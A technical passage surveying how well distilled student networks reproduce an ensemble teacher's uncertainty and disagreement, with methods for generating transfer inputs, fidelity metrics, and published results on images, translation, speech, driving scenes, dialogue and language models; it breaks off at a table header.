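Suppose two ensemble members both assign the correct class a probability of 99% on a training image. Along some direction, the first member's probability falls by 5 per unit of distance and the second's by 1. At the original image, the members agree, so the mutual information is 0. After a step of 0.05, their probabilities are about 74% and 94%, and the mutual information is 0.040 nats. The student can match both predictions on the altered image only if its own members have roughly the right slopes. Expanding the distillation loss shows this in general,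 because the loss on altered inputs equals the loss on the original plus a term that penalizes differences between the student's and teacher's Jacobians.

Nam and colleagues confirmed that ODS brought the student's Jacobians closer to the teacher's, while Gaussian noise did not significantly improve on unaltered images. The table gives their results for BatchEnsemble students of four-member teachers. The "equivalent size" is the number of independently trained networks an ensemble would need to reach the same NLL.

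| Model and transfer inputs | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 equivalent size | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 equivalent size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained on labels only | 0.204 | 1.42 | 0.755 | 1.45 |
| Student, unaltered images | 0.188 | 2.02 | 0.744 | 1.58 |
| Student, Gaussian noise | 0.187 | 2.04 | 0.761 | 1.38 |
| Student, ODS | 0.181 | 2.49 | 0.674 | 3.30 |
| Teacher | 0.167 | 4 | 0.661 | 4 |

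The rise from 1.58 to 3.30 on CIFAR-100 is impressive for a student with a quarter of the teacher's parameters, although the 3.30 has an uncertainty of ±0.77. ODS closed 84% of the NLL gap between the ordinary student and the teacher on CIFAR-100, a third of it on CIFAR-10, and only about 13% on Tiny ImageNet, where the student's network was also smaller than the teacher's.

Equivalent size does not measure how much disagreement the student preserves. It is calculated from the NLL of the averaged prediction, so a student with no disagreement could still score 4. The result most relevant to unfamiliar inputs has a similar limitation. On SVHN's house numbers, the CIFAR-100 student's predictions had an average entropy of 2.072 nats, almost the same as the teacher's 2.093. This entropy measures total uncertainty, which a student can reproduce without preserving the split between epistemic and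 aleatoric uncertainty. The direct evidence that ODS preserves disagreement is the higher divergence between the student's members on CIFAR-10 test images, which are familiar inputs.

On corrupted images, ODS improved calibration much more for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, it cut the student's ECE from 21.6% to 10.4%, close to the teacher's 9.6%. For CIFAR-10, it cut the ECE only from 19.6% to 17.8%, compared with the teacher's 9.3%, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

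ODS images also stay very close to the training set. Nam and colleagues used a step size of 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the altered images look the same as the originals. The student can learn from them how the members' predictions start to diverge at the edge of the training data, but the rate of divergence there is little help in predicting how the members will respond to a completely different kind of image.

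More disagreement among the members is not always better. When Nam and colleagues replaced the random vector in ODS with one chosen to make the classifier wrong, which turns the method into an adversarial attack, the CIFAR-10 student did worse than with unaltered inputs (accuracy 93.3% against 94.0%, NLL 0.194 against 0.188). They found that alterations that raise diversity but ruin the members' accuracy can harm the student, and they describe ODS as a heuristic without theoretical guarantees.

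### Searching for inputs that the student gets wrong

ODS uses only the teacher to choose how to change an image, so it keeps producing images on which the student may already be right. In their 2022 follow-up, Nam and colleagues look for changes that increase disagreement among the teacher's members and reduce it among the student's. This leads to the inputs where the student has the most left to learn. Early in training, it was easy to find images on which the student's members agreed. It became harder later, which Nam and colleagues attribute to the student having become diverse over a wide range of inputs.

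Other methods generate inputs from scratch. *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (2019) trains a generator network to turn random numbers into inputs on which the student and the teacher differ as much as possible, while the student learns to reduce the difference. The two take turns learning, so the generator keeps adapting to produce inputs on which the current student matches the teacher poorly.

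*Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) applies a similar idea with a diffusion model, which produces realistic images. In one example, all the men in the training photographs are old and not blond, and all the women are young and blond, so a student can tell them apart by age and hair colour alone. The method generates an image of an older woman who isn't blond, on which this shortcut fails. The paper also reports that students agreed with their teachers less on groups that were missing from the training data, which is some evidence that fidelity is lower on inputs unlike the transfer inputs, even for ordinary predictions.

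For language models, some recent work chooses among existing inputs instead. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (2026) compares ways to choose which positions in a text to distil on. It builds on the idea that a small share of positions with high entropy may carry much of the useful signal.

These generation and selection methods were designed for copying a single prediction. Copying disagreement would need a different criterion, since high entropy, for instance, also selects text that is merely ambiguous. A better score would be the gap between the teacher's mutual information and the student's, or the multi-head student's per-member loss. Both require running every ensemble member on every candidate, which offsets some of the compute saved. Running two members first, and the rest only where those two differ, would use less compute. The final targets should then exclude the first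 two members, or the selection will exaggerate the disagreement.

A search of this kind can also produce inputs strange enough to make any set of networks disagree, a risk that a fixed dataset does not have. The adversarial result above suggests that a student gains little from learning about such inputs. The diffusion method assumes that the teacher is accurate on the shifted data as well as the training data. With an ensemble as the teacher, the corresponding assumption is that its disagreement is meaningful on whatever the generator produces.

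### Why the ring does not carry over to images

The ring worked for the spirals because a modest number of points can surround the data in two dimensions. To see how the number needed depends on the dimension, we can place the data at the centre of a sphere and require every direction from the centre to be within 30 degrees of a transfer input on the surface. Each input covers a circular cap, so the number needed is at least the sphere's surface area divided by the area of one cap.

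| Dimensions | Transfer inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | At least 15 |
| 100 | More than 10³¹ |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR image) | More than 10⁹⁰⁰ |

Even this coverage would be coarse. An input on the sphere could still be half a radius from its nearest neighbour, which may well be too far for the nearest-point bound to be informative. The calculation also covers only one distance from the data. *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* calls sampling the whole input space "obviously impossible due to the curse of dimensionality". Generators do not remove this difficulty, because they choose better points but still only a limited number of them.

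The calculation is a worst case, though, because nearly all of those 10⁹⁰⁰ directions lead to images that look like static, which a deployed camera will rarely produce. Malinin and colleagues' image experiments also suggest that students generalise from one unfamiliar input to similar ones, since the test images came from datasets on which the students had not been trained. So a student needs targets only for the kinds of change that deployment is likely to bring. The developers of a self-driving car, for example, can collect unlabelled footage of snow, glare and dirty lenses.

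A sensible transfer set would therefore start with unlabelled data from the training distribution, add examples of each shift used to check the teacher, and use ODS if the members still agree on most of the set. At least one kind of shift should be held out for testing. The student has no targets for changes that nobody anticipated, and its uncertainty score may not reveal this. A separate alarm based on the distance to the nearest transfer input could help, provided the features used to measure distance do not map the unfamiliar input onto a familiar one.

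## Testing whether the student reproduces the teacher's uncertainty

An accurate, well-calibrated student may have lost the teacher's disagreement, and a faithful copy still misses whatever the teacher misses. A test therefore has to answer three separate questions:

- Is the student accurate and calibrated?
- Does its disagreement match the teacher's on each input?
- Does its uncertainty flag the inputs that matter?

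The same test data can serve for all three:

1. Collect familiar test inputs and several kinds of shifted ones, each at several levels of severity. The shifts used to check the teacher will do, as long as the student didn't train on the same examples.
2. Sort the inputs into bands by their distance to the nearest transfer input. Measure the distance in the features of some network other than the student, whose own features may hide the difference.
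3. Run the teacher and the student on every input, and store the average prediction and the disagreement of each.
4. Report every measure below separately for each band. If 9,000 of 10,000 test inputs are familiar, a pooled figure can look good even when the student fails on all the others.

### Accuracy and calibration

A student's accuracy, NLL and ECE, like an ensemble's, depend only on its average prediction. Nam and colleagues trained a BatchEnsemble student on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Its ECE was 0.9%, almost the same as its teacher's 0.8%, but its members showed very little diversity on test images.

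The KL divergence from the teacher's average prediction to the student's shows more directly than ECE whether the student copied that average, and it needs no labels. A student can have a good ECE without copying the average. On ImageNet, Ryabinin and colleagues' students had an ECE of 1.6%, better than the ensemble's 2.3%, although they were about two percentage points less accurate.

Nam and colleagues computed their figures after temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen to improve calibration. This removes general overconfidence before the measurement, so the results aren't comparable with unscaled ones. Scaling also changes the disagreement between ensemble members. A team should therefore choose its deployment temperature before measuring anything.

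### Comparing disagreement input by input

The most informative test of fidelity is a scatter plot of the student's mutual information against the teacher's, with one point per input. If the student is faithful, the points lie close to the diagonal. Jain and Bates summarised each of their plots of this kind with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both models rank the inputs in the same order, and the slope of the best-fit line through the origin, which compares the size of the two models' scores.

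A simpler measure of size is the ratio of the student's average disagreement to the teacher's. Averaging before dividing matters because the ratio for a single input can be enormous when the teacher's disagreement is close to zero.

Each of these measures misses some kinds of error. Suppose the teacher's disagreement is 0.30 nats on 100 unfamiliar inputs and 0.01 nats on 900 familiar ones, and an alarm sounds when disagreement exceeds 0.10 nats. The table compares three hypothetical students.

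| Student | Rank correlation | Ratio | Average absolute difference (nats) | Teacher's alarms that the student misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks every score to 7% of the teacher's | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Gives 0.01 on ten of the unfamiliar inputs, otherwise exact | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.003 | 10% |
| Gives 0.30 on 100 familiar inputs and 0.01 on all the rest | −0.11 | 1.00 | 0.058 | 100% |

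The student with shrunken scores has a perfect rank correlation and would have the same AUROC as the teacher, because both measures depend only on order. The student that is wrong on ten inputs has an average difference of only 0.003 nats. If those ten are all the photographs taken in snow, it has failed to reproduce the teacher's high uncertainty on snow. A scatter plot would show them as a separate cluster far below the diagonal. The last student has the right average disagreement, but its disagreement is high on the wrong inputs.

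Shrunken scores occur in practice. Jain and Bates tried to estimate a single network's epistemic uncertainty by approximating how its predictions would change if the training examples were weighted differently. Their estimates correlated with those from a standard method but were about ten times smaller.

A high rank correlation can also be easy to achieve. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, used several smaller models to estimate the uncertainty of an 8-billion-parameter language model. Their reference was the disagreement among copies of the large model with random noise added to the weights. The smaller models' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.878 with this reference before any distillation, presumably because words that are hard for one language model to predict are hard for most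 others. Distillation raised the correlation to 0.917 and had a much larger effect on the root mean squared error, which fell from 0.327 to 0.204. With even smaller models, one training method raised the rank correlation from 0.819 to 0.884 but slightly increased the error, from 0.572 to 0.593. A rank correlation therefore means little without the student's correlation before distillation and a measure of the size of its errors.

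Nam and colleagues grouped test images by the lowest confidence of any member and plotted the average divergence between members in each group. This plot helps show where disagreement disappears. But because it compares group averages, it could miss a student whose members disagree about the wrong images within a group.

### Hydra's published results

Tran and colleagues' results on the CIFAR-10 test set show how far accuracy and fidelity can diverge. Disagreement is measured in nats, and the last column gives the average absolute difference between the student's disagreement and the teacher's.

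| Model | Accuracy | NLL | Average disagreement | Difference from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (50 networks) | 92.3% | 0.239 | 0.1055 | – |
| Mean-distilled student | 89.3% | 0.360 | – | – |
| Dirichlet student | 87.3% | 0.439 | 0.0280 | 0.0877 |
| Hydra | 89.9% | 0.318 | 0.0074 | 0.0983 |

Hydra has the best accuracy and NLL of the three students, but its average disagreement is only 7% of the teacher's. The Dirichlet student is the least accurate but keeps 27%. Choosing between these two by NLL would favor Hydra, even though it loses more of the teacher's disagreement.

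A student with no disagreement on any image would have a difference of 0.1055. Hydra's difference is 0.0983, which is only about 7% lower.

Hydra's error is almost entirely underestimation. The gap between the two averages is 0.1055 − 0.0074 = 0.0981, almost exactly the average absolute difference. The two can be this close only if Hydra's disagreement hardly ever exceeds the teacher's by a meaningful amount. The published averages don't show whether Hydra ranks the images correctly, which a scatter plot would have shown. If it does, multiplying its scores by about 14 would correct much of the error, but no rescaling can fix a wrong ranking.

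Tran and colleagues acknowledge that both students' disagreement is "quite a bit smaller" than the ensemble's. In their abstract, they are more optimistic and describe Hydra as capturing the ensemble's uncertainty behaviour on both familiar and unfamiliar data. For unfamiliar data, they report only the average difference between each student and the ensemble, such as 0.361 for Hydra and 0.392 for the Dirichlet student on SVHN. Without the ensemble's own average on the same images, readers can't tell whether the students lost nearly all of its disagreement or only a small part.

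At least one of three figures in the paper's MNIST results must be wrong. The paper lists the teacher's average disagreement as 0.00001 nats and the Dirichlet student's as 0.1158, so the average absolute difference between them must be at least 0.1157. But the paper gives that difference as 0.000026, which is more than 4,000 times smaller.

The teacher's mutual information of 0.00001 nats is surprisingly low. By Pinsker's inequality, it implies that the members' class probabilities differ from their mean by at most about 0.2 percentage points on average. Fifty separately trained networks that together misclassify 1.5% of the images would normally disagree more than that, so it is safest not to draw any conclusion about fidelity from the MNIST test set.

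### Flagging the inputs that matter

The inputs that should trigger an alarm depend on the application. They might be all the inputs the student gets wrong, or only those where an error would cause harm.

AUROC is the usual measure here, but it summarises performance over every possible threshold, including ones with far more false alarms than any user would tolerate. A deployed alarm has one threshold. The miss rate is the share of inputs that should set off the alarm but don't, and it is worth computing in two ways:

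- With the teacher's threshold, for example the level of disagreement that 5% of familiar inputs exceed when the teacher runs on them.
- With a threshold chosen in the same way from the student's own scores.

Misses that disappear when the student uses its own threshold come from uncertainty scores that are too small but in the right order. The remaining misses come from scores in the wrong order, and only better distillation or a better teacher can remove them. Counting how many of these remaining misses the teacher catches shows which of the two is needed.

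Hydra's figures show how much the threshold can matter. Suppose its scores were exactly 7% of the teacher's on every image. Mutual information with ten classes can't exceed ln 10 (2.3 nats), so Hydra's scores couldn't exceed 0.16. Any higher threshold taken from the teacher would flag no images, even though Hydra's AUROC would be the same as the teacher's.

A good AUROC is also weak evidence that distillation worked. When Park, Yeom and colleagues used their uncertainty estimates to detect wrong answers to school mathematics problems, the smaller models had an AUROC of 78.5% before distillation and 78.4% after it. An AUROC above the teacher's, like that of Wang and colleagues' credal student, is not a sign that the student reproduces the teacher's uncertainty either.

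### What OOD detection leaves out

Most papers on distillation use OOD detection as their main test of epistemic uncertainty. The reasoning, as Hofman and colleagues describe it, is that an input from a distribution the model has never seen is the clearest case of ignorance, so the model's epistemic uncertainty should be high. Several papers from 2026 challenge this use of OOD detection.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the best possible score for OOD detection is the ratio

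p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

where p_ood(x) and p_id(x) are the probability densities of the input x under the unfamiliar and the familiar distribution. This ratio doesn't depend on the labels or on the model. A pickup truck from CIFAR-100 is out-of-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and a perfect detector would flag it even if the classifier recognises it as a truck.

Paplhám and colleagues propose testing whether a model's uncertainty ranks inputs by regret, which is the model's expected loss on an input minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction. Under log loss, regret is the KL divergence from the true class probabilities to the model's. One label per image isn't enough to estimate the true probabilities, so they used datasets in which several people had labelled each image, including a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty labels per image. The test removes inputs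 step by step, most uncertain first, and averages the regret over those that remain. On a normalised scale, a perfect ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

They ranked 14 uncertainty methods by this test and by OOD detection. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, and 0.04 when they came from more distant datasets. Rankings by regret from two seeds had a correlation of 0.93, so noise doesn't explain the disagreement. The rankings agreed more when the task was estimating people's ages from photographs, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47.

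Few teams can collect fifty labels per input, but selective prediction is a test that needs only one. The model declines to answer on its most uncertain inputs, and the evaluator measures the loss on the rest. On CIFAR-10, this test ranked the methods almost exactly as regret did, with a correlation of 0.96. It is less reliable when most of the remaining loss is aleatoric. On one dataset of tree photographs, where the networks had learned from the full spread of human labels, the correlation fell to 0.25.

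Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, made the true epistemic uncertainty computable by pairing real inputs from 13 tabular datasets with outputs generated from random functions with known statistics. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69.

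Wizgall and colleagues then trained the methods on white wines and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could identify red ones. Red wines differ so much chemically that distance from the training data alone detected them with an AUROC of 98%. The methods that detected them well were largely those that had closely matched the true uncertainty. The researchers next compared only red and white wines at the same distance from the training data, and the ranking by detection no longer agreed with the ranking by closeness to the true uncertainty. A deep ensemble was the best detector, at 67%, while the two methods that had come closest to the true uncertainty scored 55% and 53%. A classifier trained to tell these wines apart reached 95%, so they were still easy to distinguish.

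Given this result, reporting by distance alone is not enough, because two shifts at the same distance can have very different effects. Each distance band should contain several kinds of shift, with results reported separately for each kind. For the same reason, a good result on one unfamiliar dataset does not guarantee a good result on another.

*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) goes further and leaves OOD detection out of its main evaluation, on the grounds that detection mixes two phenomena that need not occur together. That seems too strict for a system meant to flag unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues accept detection as a relevant test in that case, and object only when researchers use it as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty in general. Paplhám and colleagues similarly ask researchers to state which decision the uncertainty is meant to support.

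This debate largely doesn't affect how we measure fidelity. We can compute the disagreement among the teacher's members exactly on every input, so comparing the student with it requires no labels and no agreed definition of epistemic uncertainty. The debate does matter for deciding whether that disagreement was worth copying.

### Controls

The measures are hard to interpret without comparisons that separate the possible causes of a bad result, or of a good one:

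- **The teacher itself**, on every test input and with the same score as the student.
- **A second ensemble**, trained like the teacher but with new seeds. If the student matches its teacher about as well as this ensemble does, the remaining error is no larger than the randomness of training an ensemble.
- **A single ordinary network and a mean-distilled student**, both scored by entropy. If the mean-distilled student misses no more of the important inputs, the extra machinery of distribution distillation brings no benefit for that alarm.
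- **The proxy distribution without a student.** For a Dirichlet student, this means fitting a Dirichlet directly to the members' outputs on each test input. Ryabinin and colleagues did this for photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The ensemble had an AUROC of 62.7%, the fitted Dirichlet 62.9% and the student 53.2%. The loss therefore came from training the student, not from the limits of the Dirichlet's shape.
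- **An untrained student**, and for average differences also an imaginary one with no disagreement at all.
- **Several seeds and several teachers.** With a pretrained ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues' 15 Dirichlet students had an average AUROC of 86.8% on SVHN with a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so a single run could easily have given 79% or 95%. Even this may understate the variation, because their teachers had members in common.
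- **Separate OOD test data.** A student that used CIFAR-100 as auxiliary data has already had targets on that kind of image, so a test on CIFAR-100 doesn't show how it treats kinds it has never met. The same applies to a dataset on which the team tuned the temperature or the strength of a penalty. Results on new examples of the auxiliary shifts are still useful next to results on shifts that the student never saw, because the difference between them shows how far the copied disagreement carries over to new kinds of input.

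## What distilled models keep near the training data and lose away from it

Some distilled students are poorly calibrated even on inputs near their training data, and some give higher disagreement scores than their teachers on unfamiliar inputs. Students mostly lose the most of the teacher ensemble's disagreement on inputs that are hard to recognise as unfamiliar, which are not always the ones farthest from the training data.

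### Small photographs

Malinin and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of three sets of small photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They distilled each ensemble into two kinds of Dirichlet student, one using only the training images and the other adding auxiliary images from another of these datasets. The table shows average results on familiar test images for three students of each kind.

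| | Single network | Teacher | Student | Student with auxiliary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error | 8.0% | 6.2% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 2.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100, error | 30.4% | 26.3% | 27.9% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 9.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, error | 41.8% | 36.6% | 37.6% | 37.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ECE | 18.3% | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |

The student is more accurate than a single network on all three datasets, but its calibration matches the teacher's only on CIFAR-10. Its ECE is four times the teacher's on CIFAR-100 and almost twice the teacher's on Tiny ImageNet. A student can therefore lose much of the ensemble's calibration even near the training data, although it usually remains better calibrated than a single network.

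Auxiliary images did not improve the Dirichlet student's calibration, which Malinin and colleagues attribute to the Dirichlet's poor fit to the members' predictions on those images. The same images reduced a mean-distilled student's ECE from 8.2% to 1.9% on CIFAR-100, but its ECE stayed at about 15% on Tiny ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, mean distillation with auxiliary images is therefore the better choice for someone who needs only calibrated predictions.

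The results are different for detecting unfamiliar images. The scores below are AUROCs, computed from entropy for the single network and from mutual information for the other models.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Single network | Teacher | Student | Student with auxiliary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.3% | 94.4% | 92.2% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.9% | 91.4% | 88.8% | 90.6% |
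| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.6% | 88.4% | 83.8% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 70.5% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LSUN | 67.5% | 69.3% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 71.7% | 78.8% | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The CIFAR-100 student kept 60–64% of the teacher's advantage over a single network, and 85–89% when distillation also used auxiliary images from CIFAR-10. The same images did not help the Tiny ImageNet student, whose score on CIFAR-100 fell by 1.4 points, more than the variation between runs.

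The CIFAR-10 student had higher uncertainty scores than the ensemble on unfamiliar images, but without auxiliary images it was worse at detecting them, probably because it also gave high scores to some familiar images. A lower AUROC therefore does not mean that the student's disagreement has shrunk. Auxiliary images brought the shape of the student's disagreement histogram closer to the ensemble's, but left it shifted towards higher values and raised the student's total and aleatoric uncertainty further above the ensemble's.

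This is the opposite of the failure the simple rule predicts. At the ensemble's alarm threshold, the CIFAR-10 student would raise more alarms than the ensemble on unfamiliar images, but also some more false alarms on familiar ones. On the same dataset, Hydra has too little disagreement, with only 7% of its teacher's on familiar test images. A Dirichlet student can also have too little, as the holes around the toy spirals showed.

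### ImageNet

Ryabinin and colleagues distilled ten ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and tested the distilled model on three variants of the dataset. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions to the original photographs. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes, such as paintings, and ImageNet-A contains photographs of familiar classes that networks often misclassify. The table gives the ECE on each variant.

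| Test images | Single network | Mean-distilled student | Dirichlet student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 11.3% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 21.3% | 15.8% | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 51.1% | 46.8% | 42.9% | 42.0% |

Every model, including the teacher, is worse calibrated on the altered images. The Dirichlet student stays within 2.3 points of the teacher throughout, while the mean-distilled student falls further behind on all three. Most of the Dirichlet student's miscalibration under these shifts therefore comes from the teacher. On ImageNet-A, the ensemble classifies only 3.9% of the images correctly, so even a perfect copy of its probabilities would be of little use.

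Ryabinin and colleagues added ImageNet-O for detection, which contains objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The "fitted Dirichlet" in the next table is the proxy distribution computed directly from the ensemble's outputs, without a student. All values are AUROCs.

| Test images | Teacher, entropy | Teacher, disagreement | Fitted Dirichlet, disagreement | Student, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
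| ImageNet-O | 54.6% | 61.2% | 56.2% | 53.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 88.8% | 87.2% | 86.5% | 84.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 82.0% | 78.1% | 81.1% | 77.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 86.1% | 84.4% | 86.3% | 81.9% |

On three of the four datasets, the student's disagreement is only 0.7 to 2.5 points worse than the teacher's at detecting the shift. But disagreement isn't needed on those three, because a single network's entropy detects the shift better than the student's disagreement does, scoring 85.8%, 79.9% and 83.0%. ImageNet-O is the only dataset where the teacher's disagreement is a better signal than its entropy, and there the student's disagreement scores 53.2%, barely above chance.

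ImageNet-O measures how hard it is to tell that an image is unfamiliar more than how far the image lies from the training data, so this result is not clearly a failure far from that data. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept only images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of ImageNet's classes. This removed the images that such a network could easily flag as unfamiliar and, as expected, a single network's entropy scores 50.7%. The student loses only 2.5 points on ImageNet-R, which includes images, such as paintings of dogs, that look less like ImageNet photographs than most of ImageNet-O does.

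The cause of the loss on ImageNet-O depends on how one measures disagreement. The ensemble's score of 62.7% in the previous section comes from a May 2021 preprint by Ryabinin and colleagues. It used reverse mutual information, which swaps the two arguments of the KL divergence, and by that measure the whole loss arose in training the student. The final version uses ordinary mutual information, and by that measure 5 of the 8 points are lost when a Dirichlet replaces the ensemble's outputs.

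In the preprint, the fitted Dirichlet was almost guaranteed to match the ensemble, because the proxy method sets the Dirichlet's precision from the ensemble's reverse mutual information. The final version's figures are a better guide for anyone who uses ordinary mutual information to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They suggest that a more flexible output distribution could recover part of the loss on ImageNet-O. Training lowers the score by another 1.8 to 4.4 points compared with the fitted Dirichlet on all four datasets.

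### Translation and speech recognition

Ryabinin and colleagues also distilled an ensemble of ten English-to-German translation models. On ordinary news text, the student's BLEU score, which measures translation quality by overlap with human translations, is 29.5, about halfway between a single model's 28.8 and the ensemble's 30.1. But its NLL on the human translations is 1.52, worse than the single model's 1.46 and the ensemble's 1.33. Ryabinin and colleagues attribute this to the student learning only from translations the ensemble produced.

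They then tested whether uncertainty could distinguish ordinary English sentences from four kinds of unusual input. The disagreement score here is reverse mutual information over the whole sentence, and the student's figures are averages over five training runs.

| Input | Teacher, entropy | Teacher, disagreement | Student, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English with the words scrambled | 83.7% | 97.4% | 97.1% |
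| Transcripts of English speech | 67.8% | 73.7% | 78.5% |
| German | 39.5% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| French | 25.0% | 73.6% | 60.1% |

An AUROC below 50% means that entropy is usually lower on the unusual input, so the ensemble is more certain about French sentences than English ones. This may be because it copies the French words unchanged, which makes each next word easy to predict. Disagreement does flag the foreign sentences, but the student loses about a third of the teacher's margin over chance on German and more than half on French. It loses almost nothing on scrambled English, even though that is hardly closer to normal text than German or French. On speech transcripts, the student does better than the teacher.

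Across the four image tests and the four translation tests, the three largest losses are on French, German and ImageNet-O, which are also the three where the teacher's entropy scores below chance or barely above it. This is possibly because ambiguity and disagreement usually rise together on the training data, so a student can predict much of the disagreement from how ambiguous an input is, without learning anything more specific about the ensemble. That shortcut would fail on inputs where the ensemble's entropy is low but its members still disagree. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly.

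A speech-recognition experiment in the same paper doesn't fit the pattern. Ryabinin and colleagues distilled six models trained on recordings of English audiobooks.

| Recordings | Teacher, entropy | Teacher, disagreement | Student, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier audiobooks | 76.9% | 77.0% | 75.5% |
| Meetings | 96.5% | 94.8% | 75.2% |
| French speech | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.8% |

The student loses nearly 20 points on meetings, although entropy works very well there. The most likely reason is that the student was undertrained, as Ryabinin and colleagues suggest. It got 7.1% of words wrong, compared with 6.1% for a single model. Distance from the training data does not explain the loss, since French speech is presumably at least as far from English audiobooks as English meetings are.

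These scores also use reverse mutual information. With ordinary mutual information, the student's AUROC was exactly 50.0% on all three sets, the same as a constant score would get, while the ensemble's was between 76.6% and 99.9%. A user could not have relied on the student's standard score to detect unfamiliar inputs. Ryabinin and colleagues mention numerical problems caused by very confident speech models, which may explain the student's result.

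### Driving scenes

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel of an image. Holder and Shafique, in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Distillation*, trained an ensemble of 25 networks on Cityscapes, a set of city street photographs. For each class at each pixel, their student network predicts a probability and the standard deviation of the 25 networks' probabilities. It learns the standard deviation by minimizing squared error.

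In one study, the student's uncertainty correlated clearly with the teacher's across the pixels of the test images, a comparison that few papers make. The study's averages for each predicted class show how the student's scores differ.

| Predicted class | Teacher's uncertainty | Student's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| Road | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| Car | 0.030 | 0.046 |
| Bus | 0.155 | 0.100 |
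| Truck | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| Wall | 0.210 | 0.155 |
| Train | 0.257 | 0.127 |
| Average over all 19 classes | 0.111 | 0.104 |

The two averages differ by only 6%, but the student's scores cover a much narrower range. The teacher's uncertainty is about nine times as high for trains as for roads, while the student's is only four times as high. Squared error would be expected to narrow the range when the student can't fully predict the disagreement, because the best guess is then closer to the average. The student therefore understates disagreement most where it is greatest, even on familiar streets. Training the teacher and the student on the same 2,975 images probably made this worse. Holder and Shafique say they would have preferred separate images for distillation but had too few.

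Holder and Shafique also tested the student on Cityscapes images with artificial fog or rain, and on photographs from a different driving dataset. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 68% on ordinary Cityscapes images to 59% in fog and about 35% in rain and on the other dataset. The median uncertainty of an image's pixels helped reveal the change, but the maximum tended to be lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so an alarm based on the most uncertain pixel would have tended to flag the wrong images. Holder and Shafique don't report the teacher's uncertainty on these images, so it's unclear whether the student lost the signal or copied the teacher correctly.

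The same gap exists elsewhere in segmentation. *DUDES* (2023) compares teacher and student uncertainty class by class, but all its experiments use Cityscapes. *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation* (2020) shows an example where the student is highly uncertain about an anomaly on the road that its teacher confidently labels as road surface. That uncertainty would be useful in a car, but this is only one image, and the student can't have learned to be uncertain there from a teacher that was confident.

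### Dialogue

In dialogue systems, a distilled student was nearly as well calibrated as its ensemble on familiar data. van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking*, studied systems that help a user find a restaurant or book a hotel. A belief tracker estimates what the user wants, and a policy then decides what to say. They trained ten trackers on random subsets of the data and distilled them into a Dirichlet student with the proxy method. The student's ECE was 7.1%, compared with 6.8% for the ensemble and 15.1% for a single tracker. A mean-distilled student reached 7.5%. One tracker takes about 78 milliseconds per turn, while all ten take 768.

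The researchers then gave the student's uncertainty to the policy. In a trial with about 550 conversations per system, users rated 71.6% of conversations as successful when the policy had the student's confidence and mutual information, and 66.3% when it had neither. The trial changed both inputs at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of mutual information. In an experiment with simulated users that did isolate it, adding mutual information to confidence raised the success rate only from 84.1% to 85.2%. A policy that used confidence and entropy from a mean-distilled student did better, at 86.8%.

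The disagreement copied from the ensemble had some practical value on ordinary conversations, though not clearly more than entropy. The experiments don't compare the student's disagreement with the ensemble's, and they don't include conversations outside the training domains.

### Language models

In *Dist2ill*, Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2025) distilled a Bayesian version of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The teacher averages ten predictions, each made with a different sample of the weights, and the student learns only that average. They trained both on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested them on what they class as small and large distribution shifts.

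| Test questions | Accuracy, teacher | Accuracy, student | ECE, teacher | ECE, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
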